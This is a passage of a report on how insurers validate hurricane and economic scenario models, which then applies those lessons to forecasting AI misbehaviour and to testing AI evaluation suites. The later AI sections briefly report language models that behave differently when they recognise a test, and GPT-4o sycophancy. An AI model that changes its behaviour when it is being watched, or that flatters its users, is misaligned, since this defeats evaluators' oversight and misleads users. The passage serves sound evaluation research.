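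The difference can be large. Suppose shares return 7% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, and the risk-free rate is 3%. In a standard model of share prices, the real chance that shares will be lower in ten years is about 23%, but in a risk-neutral set it is 44%. The 44% figure is correct for pricing a guarantee but far too high as a forecast.

### Fit to history, stability and plausible relations

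Insurers usually start by comparing the simulated events with the historical record. A hurricane model should produce storms of each strength about as often as they have occurred in each region. Florida's 125-year record includes 75 hurricanes, but only three were category 5, the strongest. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 14 years and one in 200 years. Northeast Florida had no hurricane above category 2, but by the rule of three, the true rate of such storms there could be as high as one in 42 years.

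The record is also too short to show clearly whether hurricanes cluster. If they arrived independently at the average rate, about 41 of the 125 years should have had exactly one hurricane and about 15 should have had two or more. The actual figures were 31 and 20. The difference might be chance, or a model with independent storms might understate the worst years.

A model's good fit to the historical record is weaker evidence when the modellers used the same record to build it. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has modellers use one base set of storms for both calibration and validation, so some of the agreement comes from the calibration itself. *On complex economic scenario generators* compared how well economic generators fitted past data with how well they forecast. Complex generators fitted past data better, and the extra complexity also helped to forecast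 interest rates and share returns, but it did not clearly help with inflation or dividend yields.

The next check is whether the results are stable when the insurer changes the number of simulated years. The commission requires the standard error of each county's average loss to be below 2.5% of that loss. For independent years, the relative error is

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{\text{average loss}}=\frac{\sigma/\mu}{\sqrt{n}}$$

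where $\mu$ is the average annual loss, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of simulated years. If the standard deviation is five times the average, the modeller needs 40,000 years to meet the limit.

Estimates of rare losses are less stable than estimates of average losses. In a set of 10,000 simulated years, the 50th largest loss is used to estimate the one-in-200-year loss. In the long run, however, the model could easily produce a loss that large as often as once in 155 years or as rarely as once in 270. With 100,000 simulated years, the range narrows to between once in 184 years and once in 219. More simulation can make this error as small as the insurer likes, but it adds no information about real hurricanes.

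Modellers also check that variables move together plausibly. In a Florida hurricane model, winds must weaken as the ground gets rougher, and a storm's winds must become more lopsided as it moves faster. In an economic generator, high interest rates should tend to accompany high inflation. These checks matter because each variable can match its own history while the combinations are wrong, as in the earlier example of long conversations and tool failures. Low interest rates and falling share prices together could ruin a life insurer that could survive either alone.

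### Checks against market prices

Insurers can check market-consistent generators against prices they observe every day. *Economic Scenario Generators* (Pedersen, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. The modeller chooses a group of traded options, uses the scenarios to calculate what each should cost, and compares the results with the actual prices. If the differences exceed a set tolerance, the modeller adjusts the generator and repeats the comparison.

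This again tests the generator on the data used to fit it. It shows that the generator can reproduce the chosen prices, but the insurer needs the generator for guarantees that have no market price. Holding back some traded options from the fitting and predicting their prices would be a harder test.

The martingale test checks whether the scenarios would let an investor expect a free profit. In risk-neutral scenarios, the average future value of an investment, discounted at the risk-free rate, should equal its price today:

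$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(t)\,S_i(t)\approx S(0)$$

Here $S_i(t)$ is the investment's value at time $t$ in scenario $i$, including any income reinvested, and $D_i(t)$ is the discount factor in that scenario. If a share costs $100 and the risk-free rate is 3%, its average simulated price after a year should be about $103, because $103 discounted at 3% is $100.

ASNY's *ESG Overview* (2018), a presentation to actuaries, applies the test to zero-coupon bonds, which make one fixed payment at the end, to check how cash grows in the scenarios. The average rarely matches exactly because the number of scenarios is limited. Pauling, a director at the software company Conning, therefore describes a report that gives the average with a 95% confidence interval. With 10,000 scenarios and a standard deviation of $20, the interval extends about 39 cents either side of the average, so an average of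 $100.30 would pass and one of $101 would fail.

A useless set of scenarios can pass the martingale test. If the share rose by 3% in every scenario, the discounted average would be $100. But an option to buy the share for $103 would never pay anything, while in a market with 20% volatility it would cost about $8. Comparing option prices with market prices would reveal the mistake, so modellers need both checks.

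A real-world set should usually fail the martingale test. If shares return 7% on average, the discounted average value of $100 of shares after a year is about $103.90. The extra $3.90 is the reward investors expect for taking the risk, and removing it to pass the test would make the set a less accurate forecast.

### Sensitivity, real losses and outside experts

Sensitivity tests show how far the results depend on uncertain assumptions. In a hurricane model, one such assumption is the factor that converts winds higher up into winds near the ground. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has modellers try values from 0.80 to 0.95. If damage rose with the cube of wind speed, going from the lowest value to the highest would increase damage by two-thirds.

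The commission requires modellers to vary all the inputs at once, because changing one at a time would not show how they interact. A form for new or substantially changed wind models specifies 100 random combinations for each of three storm strengths. Modellers must also work out which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in the losses. An input with a strong effect on losses adds little uncertainty if scientists know its value precisely.

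Comparing modelled losses with actual losses is the closest insurers come to testing predictive validity. Florida's standards require a model to reproduce past hurricane losses without bias when checked against claims from more than two insurers, including the state-backed Citizens. The comparison must cover hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian and, as far as data are available, the 2024 hurricanes Helene and Milton.

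In these comparisons, the modeller gives the model the characteristics of a real storm. A good result shows that the model can estimate damage from a known storm, but not that it can estimate how often such storms will come. A model could therefore reproduce all five losses and still put the one-in-200-year loss far too low. The commission has a separate standard that tests frequency and damage together, which requires the modelled average annual loss to be statistically compatible with the historical one. With 75 hurricanes in 125 years, that standard can detect a large error in the average, but it is much less useful for checking the extremes.

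Experts then review what the tests cannot settle. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) describes a four-day visit in March 2025 to examine Moody's hurricane models. The full team has 11 specialists, including meteorologists, statisticians, engineers and actuaries. They can see methods that companies keep secret from competitors, but outsiders can't check all of their evidence. Even the comparison with Citizens' claims may remain a trade secret. In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology and statistics, so it depended heavily on this team.

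For real-world economic generators, modellers apply expert judgement earlier. Pedersen and colleagues give the example of choosing a long-run level for the yield on ten-year US government bonds. The yield had averaged 7.0% over the previous 40 years, but professional forecasters expected 3.3% for 2016. Modellers cannot determine which figure to use by testing the simulated paths.

### Why nobody can check the tail directly

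Capital rules often depend on the one-in-200-year loss, which is far out in the tail of the curve. Thirty years is a long time for an insurer to have kept comparable records, but the chance that they contain even one such loss is

$$1-0.995^{30}\approx14\%$$

Now suppose that the model is wrong, and that the loss it rates as one-in-200 is really a one-in-50-year loss. The chance of seeing no such loss in 30 years is

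$$0.98^{30}\approx55\%$$

More often than not, 30 years would therefore pass without any sign that the model was faulty. Such a quiet period would be weak evidence in the model's favour, because it is only 1.6 times as likely when the true risk is one in 200 as when it is one in 50.

The insurer would need 148 years of records to have a 95% chance of at least one such loss under the one-in-50 risk. A single loss would still not prove the model wrong, since one would occur about half the time even if the model were correct. Combining the records of many insurers helps less than it might seem, because one hurricane can hit them all. The climate, the buildings and the coastal population would also change over 148 years.

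Insurers check the parts of a model separately because they have more data on the parts. They can test the simulated winds against weather station readings and the damage estimates against thousands of claims. They can't test this way whether the parts combine correctly in a disaster larger than any on record. Florida's standards call for estimates of losses as rare as one in 10,000 years, about 80 times the length of the storm record, so these estimates depend almost entirely on the model's assumptions.

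### What European law requires beyond a good fit

Solvency II, the European Union's main law on insurers' finances, requires each insurer to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible outcomes over the next year. An insurer can calculate this amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, its own internal model. Articles 120 to 126 of the directive set the conditions for internal models, and several have little to do with statistical fit.

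Article 120, known as the use test, requires an insurer to show that it uses the model widely in running the business, including to manage risk, make decisions and allocate capital. An insurer that used a model only to satisfy its supervisor would benefit from any error that lowered its capital requirement. If it also set prices with the model, the same error would lead it to sell policies too cheaply, so its managers would have a reason to look for mistakes. But managers can still use and trust an inaccurate model for years.

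EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, publishes the text of Article 121 as *Statistical quality standards*. The article requires an insurer's model to use realistic assumptions, current and credible information, and complete data that the insurer updates at least once a year. The model must also cover every material risk. The article prescribes no particular method, but the model must rank risks well enough for the insurer to rely on it in its decisions.

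A more detailed rule, which the legal database Better Regulation reproduces, requires the model's results to reflect relevant changes in the insurer's risks and to stay stable when the inputs change in ways that don't matter. For example, an insurer's estimated hurricane loss should rise if it doubles its business on the coast, but should stay the same if it lists the same houses in a different order.

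Article 122 covers calibration. An insurer may model a different period or use a different risk measure, but the resulting capital must protect customers as well as the one-year 99.5% standard does. Supervisors may also require the insurer to run its model on a benchmark portfolio with outside assumptions. This can show that one company's model is far more optimistic than others, but not which is right.

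Article 123 requires profit-and-loss attribution. At least once a year, the insurer must review the causes of profits and losses in each major business unit and show how the model's risk categories explain them. Suppose a unit loses €100 million and the insurer traces €45 million to storms and €35 million to falling bond prices, both of which the model includes. If the other €20 million came from court rulings that made old claims more expensive, and the model has no category for such rulings, the insurer has found a gap in the model.

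Attribution is useful because insurers can use it in ordinary years to find causes of loss that their models omit, without waiting for a catastrophe. However, explaining a loss afterwards is easier than estimating its probability beforehand, and a model with a category for every euro lost could still rate a one-in-50-year storm as one-in-200.

EIOPA's *Validation standards*, the text of Article 124, requires insurers to validate their models regularly, including by testing the results against experience. Insurers must compare the whole forecast distribution with past losses and all important new information, and test whether the results are stable and how sensitive they are to the main assumptions. New information can expose a weakness in the model before any loss occurs, as when engineers discover that a common type of roof fails at lower wind speeds than the model assumes.

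Under Article 125, the insurer must document the model and state the circumstances in which it does not work effectively. Under Article 126, an insurer that buys a model or data from another company must still pass all of these tests.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) changes little of this. It adds a paragraph to Article 122 but leaves the other six articles as they were. The new paragraph covers the volatility adjustment, which reduces the effect of bond-market swings on the value of insurers' obligations. Countries may let insurers include changes in this adjustment in their internal models, but only if the capital requirement does not fall below the directive's floors. The directive also requires insurers with internal models to report every two years what their capital requirement would be under the standard formula. According to LexisNexis' *EU Solvency II*, the directive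 came into force on 28 January 2025 and countries must apply it from 30 January 2027.

### Florida's definition of an accurate model

Florida's legislature created the hurricane commission in 1995 so that home insurance rates would be neither excessive nor inadequate. To justify the hurricane part of their rates, insurers must use methods or models that the commission has accepted, without adjusting them. This stops a company from altering a model to support the price it wants, but it also stops the company from correcting an error it has found, at least until the modeller submits a new version.

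Under state law, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology decides whether models are accurate or reliable. The law defines neither word, so the commission supplies its own definitions. By its definitions, a model is accurate if it meets the commission's standards, even if it does not match known facts exactly. A model is reliable if repeated use gives statistically similar results without known bias.

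By this definition, a model that passes the checks is accurate. This works for a regulator who has to approve or reject a model, but calling a model "accurate" then provides no evidence about future losses beyond the checks themselves. The commission partly makes up for this by revising its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year as the science changes. For example, the 2025 edition allows modellers to adjust the storm record for climate change, but they must justify the adjustment and show how it changes the number of storms.

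### The US regulators' economic scenarios

US insurance regulators now supply the scenarios for life insurers themselves. Conning, which built the new scenario generator, reports that the regulators adopted it for reserves and capital in their 2026 Valuation Manual, replacing an older one from the American Academy of Actuaries. The *Generator of Economic Scenarios (GOES) Model Governance Framework* sets out how the NAIC, the state regulators' association, controls the generator. Each month Conning produces 10,000 scenarios for interest rates, shares and bond funds, which insurers across the country use. The NAIC rates the models as high-risk, partly because one error could affect the whole industry.

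The regulators judge the scenarios by stylised facts, which describe in words how markets should behave, and by numerical acceptance criteria. The criteria are meant to reflect history while allowing for plausible, more extreme conditions. In one version, no more than 0.5% of scenarios may have a one-year interest rate above 18% at any time in the first 30 years. If the 20-year rate starts at 3%, its average over the next decade should have a 1st percentile of 1.62% and a 99th percentile of 6.55%. In some scenarios, losses on corporate bonds should also exceed the extra interest that investors receive for the risk.

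Regulators set these limits using both data and judgement. The NAIC's *Generator of Economic Scenarios (GOES) Stylized Facts and Acceptance Criteria* (2023), an earlier draft, had an upper bound of 20% on the three-month rate. There have been too few episodes of very high interest rates to determine the exact limit from historical data. The framework therefore allows for judgement, so failing a criterion may mean that the model needs revision but does not lead to automatic rejection.

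Before adopting the generator, the regulators tested how it would affect typical insurance products and ran two field tests with insurers. These tests can show that reasonable-looking scenarios have absurd effects on capital. They also show companies how much a change would cost them, so the companies' objections may reflect their own interests as well as faults in the scenarios.

Conning develops and runs the models and does much of the validation. As a safeguard, the NAIC's staff calculate the scenario statistics independently each month before the scenarios are released. Every year Conning also compares the projections with what markets did. One year is a small sample, and the actual interest rate will fall outside even a correct generator's central 90% range about one year in ten. Every five years Conning recalibrates the generator, and the regulators consider whether it is still suitable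 for its purpose.

### Fitness for purpose

In actuarial standards, fitness for purpose depends on what the user needs the model for. The NAIC takes its definition of intended purpose from the US actuarial standard on modelling, which defines it as the goal or question the model addresses in a particular assignment. The actuary must use professional judgement to confirm that the model reasonably meets that purpose.

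The Actuarial Standards Board's *Catastrophe Modeling (for All Practice Areas)* (2021) also defines intended purpose. The standard applies to models of hurricanes, earthquakes, terrorist acts and pandemics, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *ASB Adopts Revision of ASOP No. 38*. In Australia, the Actuaries Institute's *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2024) suggests questions that actuaries should ask about a model, given why they need its results.

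The same model can therefore be fit for one decision and unfit for another. Suppose a hurricane model overstates every loss by 20%. An insurer could safely use it to decide which of two counties is riskier, because the error does not change their order. But if the insurer used it to set premiums, customers would pay too much. Pedersen and colleagues similarly say that in economic scenarios, rare short-term events may matter most for one-year capital, while long-run averages and volatility may matter more for choosing investments.

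The US standard sets no maximum error for either use. An actuary has to decide how much error is acceptable for a particular decision, and two competent actuaries could disagree about the same test results.

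## How well validated insurance scenarios predicted losses, and what carries over to AI

Validated insurance models have a mixed forecasting record. They have shown insurers risks of loss that were not apparent from past claims, but they have also overstated hurricane losses fourfold over five years and omitted major causes of loss.

### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew hit South Florida on 24 August 1992, before catastrophe models were in wide use. Insurers then estimated possible hurricane losses from the premiums they collected (Insurance Post, *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*). Andrew cost them about $15.5 billion and made 11 of them insolvent (AIR Worldwide, *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*). The insolvencies left nearly 25,000 claims, worth $500 million, unpaid (PropertyCasualty360, 2007).

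Florida's previous major hurricane had come 17 years earlier, so recent claims contained nothing similar. By the rule of three, 17 years without a major hurricane are compatible with one as often as every six years. Premiums were no better a guide, because a company that charges too little for a risk will also underestimate its possible losses. The actuary Martin Simons concluded in *Catastrophe Models* (2012) that claims data are not a credible basis for pricing rare events.

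AIR Worldwide, a modelling company, estimated within hours of the hurricane's landfall that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Insurers were sceptical, but the final total was 19% higher than that estimate. The simulation succeeded only in estimating damage, because AIR already knew the storm's track and strength. The model had not been through Florida's official checks, because the state did not create its hurricane commission until 1995.

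### Five-year forecasts after 2005

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers more than $80 billion. In 2006 the three main modelling companies, AIR, EQECAT and Risk Management Solutions (RMS), introduced forecasts for the next five years. Until then they had estimated storm frequency from a century of records, but the Atlantic had been unusually warm since 1995, and warm water tends to produce more storms. Clark (2009), who had founded AIR and by then ran another risk-modelling firm, reports that all three raised expected annual losses by 35% to 40%.

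The table compares the forecasts with insured losses from 2006 to 2010, which PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported from a later study by Clark's firm. The long-term average of about $10 billion a year is Clark's estimate.

| Forecast | Predicted losses, 2006–2010 | Ratio to actual losses ($15.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | $50 billion | 3.3 |
| AIR | $60.4 billion | 4.0 |
| RMS | $67.2 billion | 4.4 |
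| EQECAT | $68.2 billion | 4.5 |

The long-term average was also far too high, accounting for about $35 billion of RMS's $52 billion excess. The five-year adjustment added only $17 billion. Such misses are common because a few storms cause most of the damage. The peer-reviewed study *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (Pielke, 2009) puts average annual damage at $11.3 billion but the median at $1.2 billion, so most years fall far below the average.

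The modellers made this point in replies that PropertyCasualty360 (2011) printed three days after the first article. RMS said that its model estimates an average rather than predicting the number of storms in one five-year period. David Smith of EQECAT added that the result depends on the starting year. Losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 but $15 billion a year from 2004, which is close to the models' $12 billion to $13 billion. But the companies issued their forecasts in response to the 2004 and 2005 storms, so including those years would partly test the forecasts on the data that prompted them. Clark agreed, and said "the whole point" was that five years are too few to judge.

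Storm counts vary less than losses, so they allow a firmer test. According to Pielke, RMS forecast 2.1 landfalling US hurricanes a year, against a long-term average of 1.5, but only four made landfall in five years. None hit Florida, although St. John's *Florida Insurers rely on dubious storm model* says RMS's model had predicted most of the landfalls there. If storms arrive independently, the chance of four or fewer in five years is about 2% at RMS's rate and 13% at the long-term rate. Exactly four landfalls are about five times as likely at the long-term rate, which is real evidence against the forecast but does not refute it.

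How long would a clear answer take? If the long-term rate is correct, the number of years before the evidence favours it by 20 to 1 is, on average, about

$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.5\ln(1.5/2.1)+(2.1-1.5)}\approx31$$

RMS was therefore right that five years could not settle the question. For the same reason, no customer could have properly checked a five-year forecast before it expired.

RMS also defended its method with hindcasts, which apply a forecasting method to past periods. It told InsuranceERM (*RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling*) that its method beat the long-term average over the five-year periods of the previous 50 years. A hindcast is weaker evidence than a forecast because the developers already know what happened. Pielke, who took part in RMS's 2008 consultation of experts, warns that some methods will succeed by luck when enough people try. In one set of 20 models,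 forecasts ranged from more than 8% below the historical average to 43% above it, so at least one was almost certain to do well.

The forecasts later missed in the other direction. RMS (2017) weighted 13 climate models by how well they had predicted past periods, and its forecast fell below the long-term average for the first time. The 2017 hurricane season then became one of the busiest and costliest on record. RMS kept the forecast, which still gave the very largest US losses a higher probability than the long-term model did. One season cannot refute the forecast, but RMS's forecasts were high before a quiet period and low before an active season, as they would be if they mostly followed recent years.

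### What the outside review caught

The five-year models had passed some checks. Two outside hurricane scientists, Kerry Emanuel and Jim Elsner, had reviewed AIR's method, and RMS had based its rates on a panel of experts. RMS also submitted its model to Florida's commission, whose reviewers found that it did not meet several standards. Claims Journal (2007) reports that they could not verify that RMS's method for choosing and questioning experts was acceptable. RMS withdrew the model in May 2007 and went back to its long-term version, which the commission certified that year.

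Only one season of the forecast period had passed by then. The reviewers could still object because they examined how RMS had produced its rates, which required no record of outcomes. The quiet years that followed do not prove the reviewers right, since the long-term model also predicted far too much damage. But their review was the only check that stopped a five-year model from being used to set insurance rates in Florida, while most states allowed such models.

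Both sides had a stake in the loss estimates. Pielke notes that higher predicted losses led directly to higher premiums, which benefited many of RMS's clients. Robert Hartwig, the insurance industry's chief economist, accused Florida of "wholesale denial over hurricanes". An outside reviewer can have a stake in a low estimate, as a modeller can in a high one.

### Katrina and Ian

Even when the storm itself is known, a model can badly misestimate the loss. RMS's first estimate for Hurricane Katrina in August 2005 was $10 billion to $25 billion, and AIR's was $12 billion to $26 billion, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Katrina damage estimates range from $9 to $26 billion*. By October, ISO (2005), which compiles the industry's claims, had announced a preliminary total of $34.4 billion.

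Flooding in New Orleans was a large part of the problem. Claims Journal (2005) reports that on 9 September RMS raised its estimate to between $40 billion and $60 billion, including $15 billion to $25 billion for the flood. The October count was below that range but above AIR Worldwide's final estimate of $26.1 billion, which also included flooding. These comparisons are rough because the estimates did not all cover the same kinds of property.

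ProgramBusiness' *Katrina Drove Criticism, Change and Innovation in Cat Models* reports that modellers also blamed insurers for supplying inaccurate data about buildings. RMS later identified several factors that raise costs after a disaster, including shortages of labour and materials and the long evacuation of a city.

According to Pielke, Dowton and colleagues in *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*, reviewers in the late 1990s typically examined a catastrophe model's historical inputs, its sensitivity to assumptions, its agreement with other models and its developers' credentials. A model could pass all these checks while omitting a major cause of loss, especially if competing models omitted it too.

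Modellers knew that lawsuits over Hurricane Ian in 2022 could be costly, but they treated them differently in their estimates. Verisk (2022) estimated losses of $42 billion to $57 billion, excluding litigation. Clark's firm estimated $63 billion, including $13 billion for litigation, according to Insurance Insider US's *KCC Ian loss estimate includes $13bn litigation loading*. Insurance Insider ILS's *Hurricane Ian the gravity defying Florida loss* reports that claims totalled $47.4 billion at the end of 2022, or roughly $60 billion with the cost of handling claims and some public flood insurance. Which estimate was more accurate depends on what counts as a loss, because Verisk's range includes the lower total and the estimate from Clark's firm is close to the higher one.

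The missing costs had a clearer effect at Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. According to Intelligent Insurer (2022), Citizens first expected to pay $2.3 billion to $2.6 billion, based on a single hurricane model, then raised its estimate to $3.8 billion to account for litigation and other claims costs.

Florida's commission had certified at least one major model for this period, version 21 of RMS's, but the effect of one roofing rule on claims remained uncertain. RMS had warned that the rule, which required full replacement of roofs with as little as 25% damage, could substantially raise claims, and it included an alternative damage estimate to show customers the effect.

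Even a count of claims may not be final for years. Milliman's *The Florida property insurance market ran aground* found that, in a sample of four Florida insurers, estimates of losses from Hurricane Irma at least doubled between mid-2018 and 2022, and one rose almost fourfold. The storm had struck in 2017, but customers were still filing new claims and reopening old ones.

### When interest rates fell below zero

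Economic scenarios can fail when conditions move outside the range of past experience they were based on. Solvency II's standard formula, used by insurers without an approved internal model, defined a one-in-200-year fall in interest rates as a percentage of the current rate. In an example from EIOPA (2018), a ten-year rate of 2% falls by 34%, to 1.32%. The same percentage produces a smaller fall at lower rates and none at zero.

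The European supervisors' committee that preceded EIOPA had recognised the danger and proposed a minimum fall of one percentage point, but the final rules left this out. In the year to June 2012, the ten-year euro rate fell from 3.3% to 1.4%, whereas a 34% fall would have taken it only to 2.2%. Some rates later went below zero, which BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, said the method could not handle.

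EIOPA still considered the formula convincing when rates were high, so it would have passed a test limited to such periods. Some respondents to EIOPA's consultation said the test period was too short. Others defended smaller shocks at low rates because larger ones would raise capital requirements when insurers are already under pressure. That can justify a lower requirement, but it does not make the formula a good estimate of a one-in-200-year fall in rates.

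EIOPA's first attempt at a replacement also did badly. In its historical test, the ten-year euro rate fell below the supposed one-in-200-year limit on 210 days. A revised version reduced this to 22 days, which is 0.5% of the roughly 4,450 overlapping one-year periods in the data, as intended. However, the revised method set the limit at the 0.5% point of the same data, which guarantees about 22 breaches. The result therefore confirms that EIOPA did the calculation correctly but provides little evidence about future rates.

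EIOPA recommended the change in February 2018, but the European Commission postponed it to its 2020 review. The old US scenario generator had a similar fault, as it never produced negative rates. Conning (2020) noted that US three-month yields had been negative less than 0.4% of the time, and that five- and ten-year yields had never been negative. Comparing the generator's scenarios with US history would therefore barely have revealed the omission.

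### Insurance and AI compared

Some insurance specialists have begun to apply these lessons to other models. The broker Gallagher uses the history of natural-catastrophe models to anticipate problems with models of cyber attacks. WTW's *Rethinking catastrophe model evaluation by getting out of model land* (2024) says that AI models make judgements too, but not necessarily transparently. Neither firm makes the comparison below, which is an inference from the two fields' records.

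**Outcome data.** AI developers can collect data on common faults much faster than insurers can on hurricanes. Distinguishing 2.1 hurricanes a year from 1.5 takes about 47 storms, or roughly three decades of records. Distinguishing 21 faults per 100,000 replies from 15 takes about the same number of faults, or roughly 310,000 graded replies. OpenAI's search for new faults in GPT-5.4 covered about 700,000 conversations, so a single sample can be large enough. For faults 10,000 times rarer, a developer would need about three billion graded replies, and most of this advantage disappears.

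Insurers can often check their forecasts against a more independent outcome than OpenAI, which used the same grader for both its forecasts and its production traffic. Policyholders file claims whether or not an insurer's model predicted them, and the modeller does not decide which losses count. However, claims data are slow to arrive and disputed.

Florida's outside reviewers can inspect confidential methods before an insurance model affects prices. Independent evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute test AI models, but those tests don't review the developers' forecasts. Williams and colleagues registered a wrong baseline rate for fabricated facts and noticed the error only after seeing the outcomes. A reviewer with access to the data could have caught it beforehand.

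European insurers with internal models must explain their profits and losses every year, whereas OpenAI explained its failure to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy voluntarily. Insurers also lose money when they underestimate losses, and sometimes fail as a result. Overestimates can be profitable for them, as the dispute over the five-year forecasts showed. AI developers are tempted to underestimate misbehaviour, because doing so allows an earlier release while users bear much of the harm. OpenAI did withdraw the GPT-4o update and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so developers do lose something when faults are known, but they face no penalty for the forecasting error itself, even when a forecast is 21 times too low.

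A hurricane behaves the same whether or not anyone simulates it, but Hsu and Arnesen found that language models may behave differently when they are tested. A good result in either a storm simulation or an AI test can mislead if the test is inaccurate, but the AI result can also mislead because the model recognised the test. This difference is smaller for the part of an insurer's loss that depends on more than the storm itself, since homeowners, builders and lawyers respond to insurance rules.

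Insurers and AI developers both use past data to forecast under changing conditions. Florida's storm record covers 125 years, but an AI developer starts a new record with each model and may also change its measuring tools, as OpenAI did after its GPT-5.5 forecasts. Forecasts in both fields also miss causes that nobody included, such as the flooding of a city or a model's habit of using a browser as a calculator.

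In 2006 three competing companies raised their loss estimates by similar amounts because they relied on the same data and the same theory about warm water. All three were wrong in the same direction. AI evaluations that use the same model as grader or the same kind of invented scenario can also agree without being accurate.

### Which practices carry over

Comparing forecasts with a simple public baseline applies directly to AI. *Catastrophe Models: Boon or Bane?* argued that a catastrophe model has skill only if it outperforms a public benchmark. OpenAI's forecasts correlated highly with the actual rates, but its GPT-5.4 simulation did no better on average than the previous model's rates, which could not have been seen from the correlation alone.

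Tracing errors to their causes also works for AI. OpenAI found that its largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. After Katrina, insurers used similar findings to add new parts to their models.

Outside review of methods should carry over too, although the evidence from AI is less direct. *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season on the RMS Medium-Term Rate* (Sabbatelli-Goodyer, 2018) describes an unusual practice that should also carry over. Before the 2018 season, RMS published how different outcomes would change its next forecast. A quiet season would keep the forecast below average, while one major US landfall would push it slightly above, so customers could see that a single storm mattered a great deal. An AI developer could likewise state before release which production rates would make it revise its simulation.

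Other insurance practices need changes before they can be used for AI. Insurers' sensitivity tests vary physical or economic assumptions, but an AI evaluator must also vary what the model believes about the test, because stating the test's purpose greatly changed the results in Hsu and Arnesen's experiments. Insurers check damage estimates by feeding data from real storms into their models. Developers can similarly replay real conversations, but they must also measure how often the AI model suspects it is being tested.

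AI evaluation suites also have to be validated more often than insurance scenarios. The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) recommends validating economic scenarios at every release, and warns that it may not be obvious whether a sudden market change is temporary. For AI, validating only when a new model is released would not be often enough, because fault rates can change considerably while a model is deployed. A developer would also need to repeat the validation after important changes to instructions, tools or safeguards.

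Two insurance practices do not carry over to AI, at least for now. Insurers can compare market-consistent generators with option prices, but nobody trades contracts whose prices depend on how often a model will deceive its users. Insurers also use physical knowledge, such as how winds weaken over rough ground, to extend their loss curves far beyond the historical record. AI evaluators have no comparably tested account of how severe failures arise. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from smaller sets of prompts to larger ones, and their results were often far off even though both sets came from the same source. An estimate of a one-in-200-year loss is hard to defend even with a century of storm records and well-understood physics, and a similar estimate for a new AI model would have much less evidence to support it.

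## What a fitness-for-purpose test for an AI evaluation suite would involve

Actuaries judge a catastrophe model against one intended purpose, and evaluators can judge an AI evaluation suite the same way. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should validate the particular claim they base on a test, not the test itself. If a model solves olympiad mathematics problems, it can probably also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model reasons as well as a human expert.

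A fitness-for-purpose test therefore starts from one decision and checks whether the suite predicts well enough to support it. Developers and researchers already carry out parts of such a test, and others have proposed more. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Chan wants developers to predict results before seeing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits whose conclusions lapse when the model or its use changes. The table puts these ideas into seven steps. Steps with no name in the last column extend an existing practice or borrow one from insurance.

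| Step | Existing practice | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision, population, behaviour and tolerable error | Evaluators state an objective | Set the acceptable risk first (Salaudeen and colleagues); declare assumptions (Barnett and Thiergart) |
| 2. Check graders against human labels | Anthropic recommends it | Check them at realistic failure rates |
| 3. Compare the test with real use | OpenAI compares some features | Verify that the tested system is the deployed one (Brundage and colleagues) |
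| 4. Freeze forecasts and score them against a baseline | OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 | Test developers' predictions routinely (Chan) |
| 5. Measure sensitivity with planted faults | Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute do this in research | Use it to validate suites (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young) |
| 6. Trace each incident to an item that predicted it, or record a gap | OpenAI has built tests from some incidents | Trace every incident |
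| 7. Set conditions for revalidation | Developers test each new model | Let approval lapse after a material change (Brundage and colleagues) |

### Name the decision and the tolerable error

Suppose that a retailer uses a language model to answer customers and plans to replace it with a newer one. Both models sometimes tell a customer that a refund has gone through when it has not, and a team of staff corrects these mistakes. The retailer's suite predicts that the new model will make 10 of them per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply from the model. The retailer wants to use the suite for three decisions:

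- which of the two models to use
- whether to shrink the team, which could then handle at most 15 failures per 100,000 turns
- whether to give the model access to the full customer database, which it must never disclose

All three decisions concern the same population, the retailer's current customers, but the retailer can accept different errors in each. To choose a model, it can accept any error that leaves the two models in the right order. To shrink the team, it needs the real rate to be no more than 1.5 times the forecast. To open the database, it needs failures to be so unlikely that none will occur in years of use.

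Official guidance already covers part of this step. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends that they define their purpose before choosing a test, and consider whether the test should predict a real-world outcome or measure an abstract concept. OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluators test into three types: what a model can do, how well a safeguard works, and how models compare under equal conditions. None of these types covers how often a released model will misbehave, so an evaluation can fit OpenAI's scheme without forecasting that rate.

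Salaudeen and colleagues recommend setting the maximum acceptable risk in advance and demanding stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater. A developer who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose one that the suite passes.

Barnett and Thiergart add a list of assumptions for outside experts to review. Their paper concerns dangerous capabilities, and three of its assumptions apply to any existing model: the evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous task, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. The retailer's list would include the assumption that its simulated payment system behaves like the real one. Writing this assumption down lets the retailer check whether it is true.

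### Check the graders at realistic failure rates

The International Network recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. When failures are rare, such a sample provides almost no information about what the grader misses. At 10 failures per 100,000 turns, a random sample of 1,000 turns has a 90% chance of containing none. A grader that never flags anything would then agree with the human reviewers on every turn.

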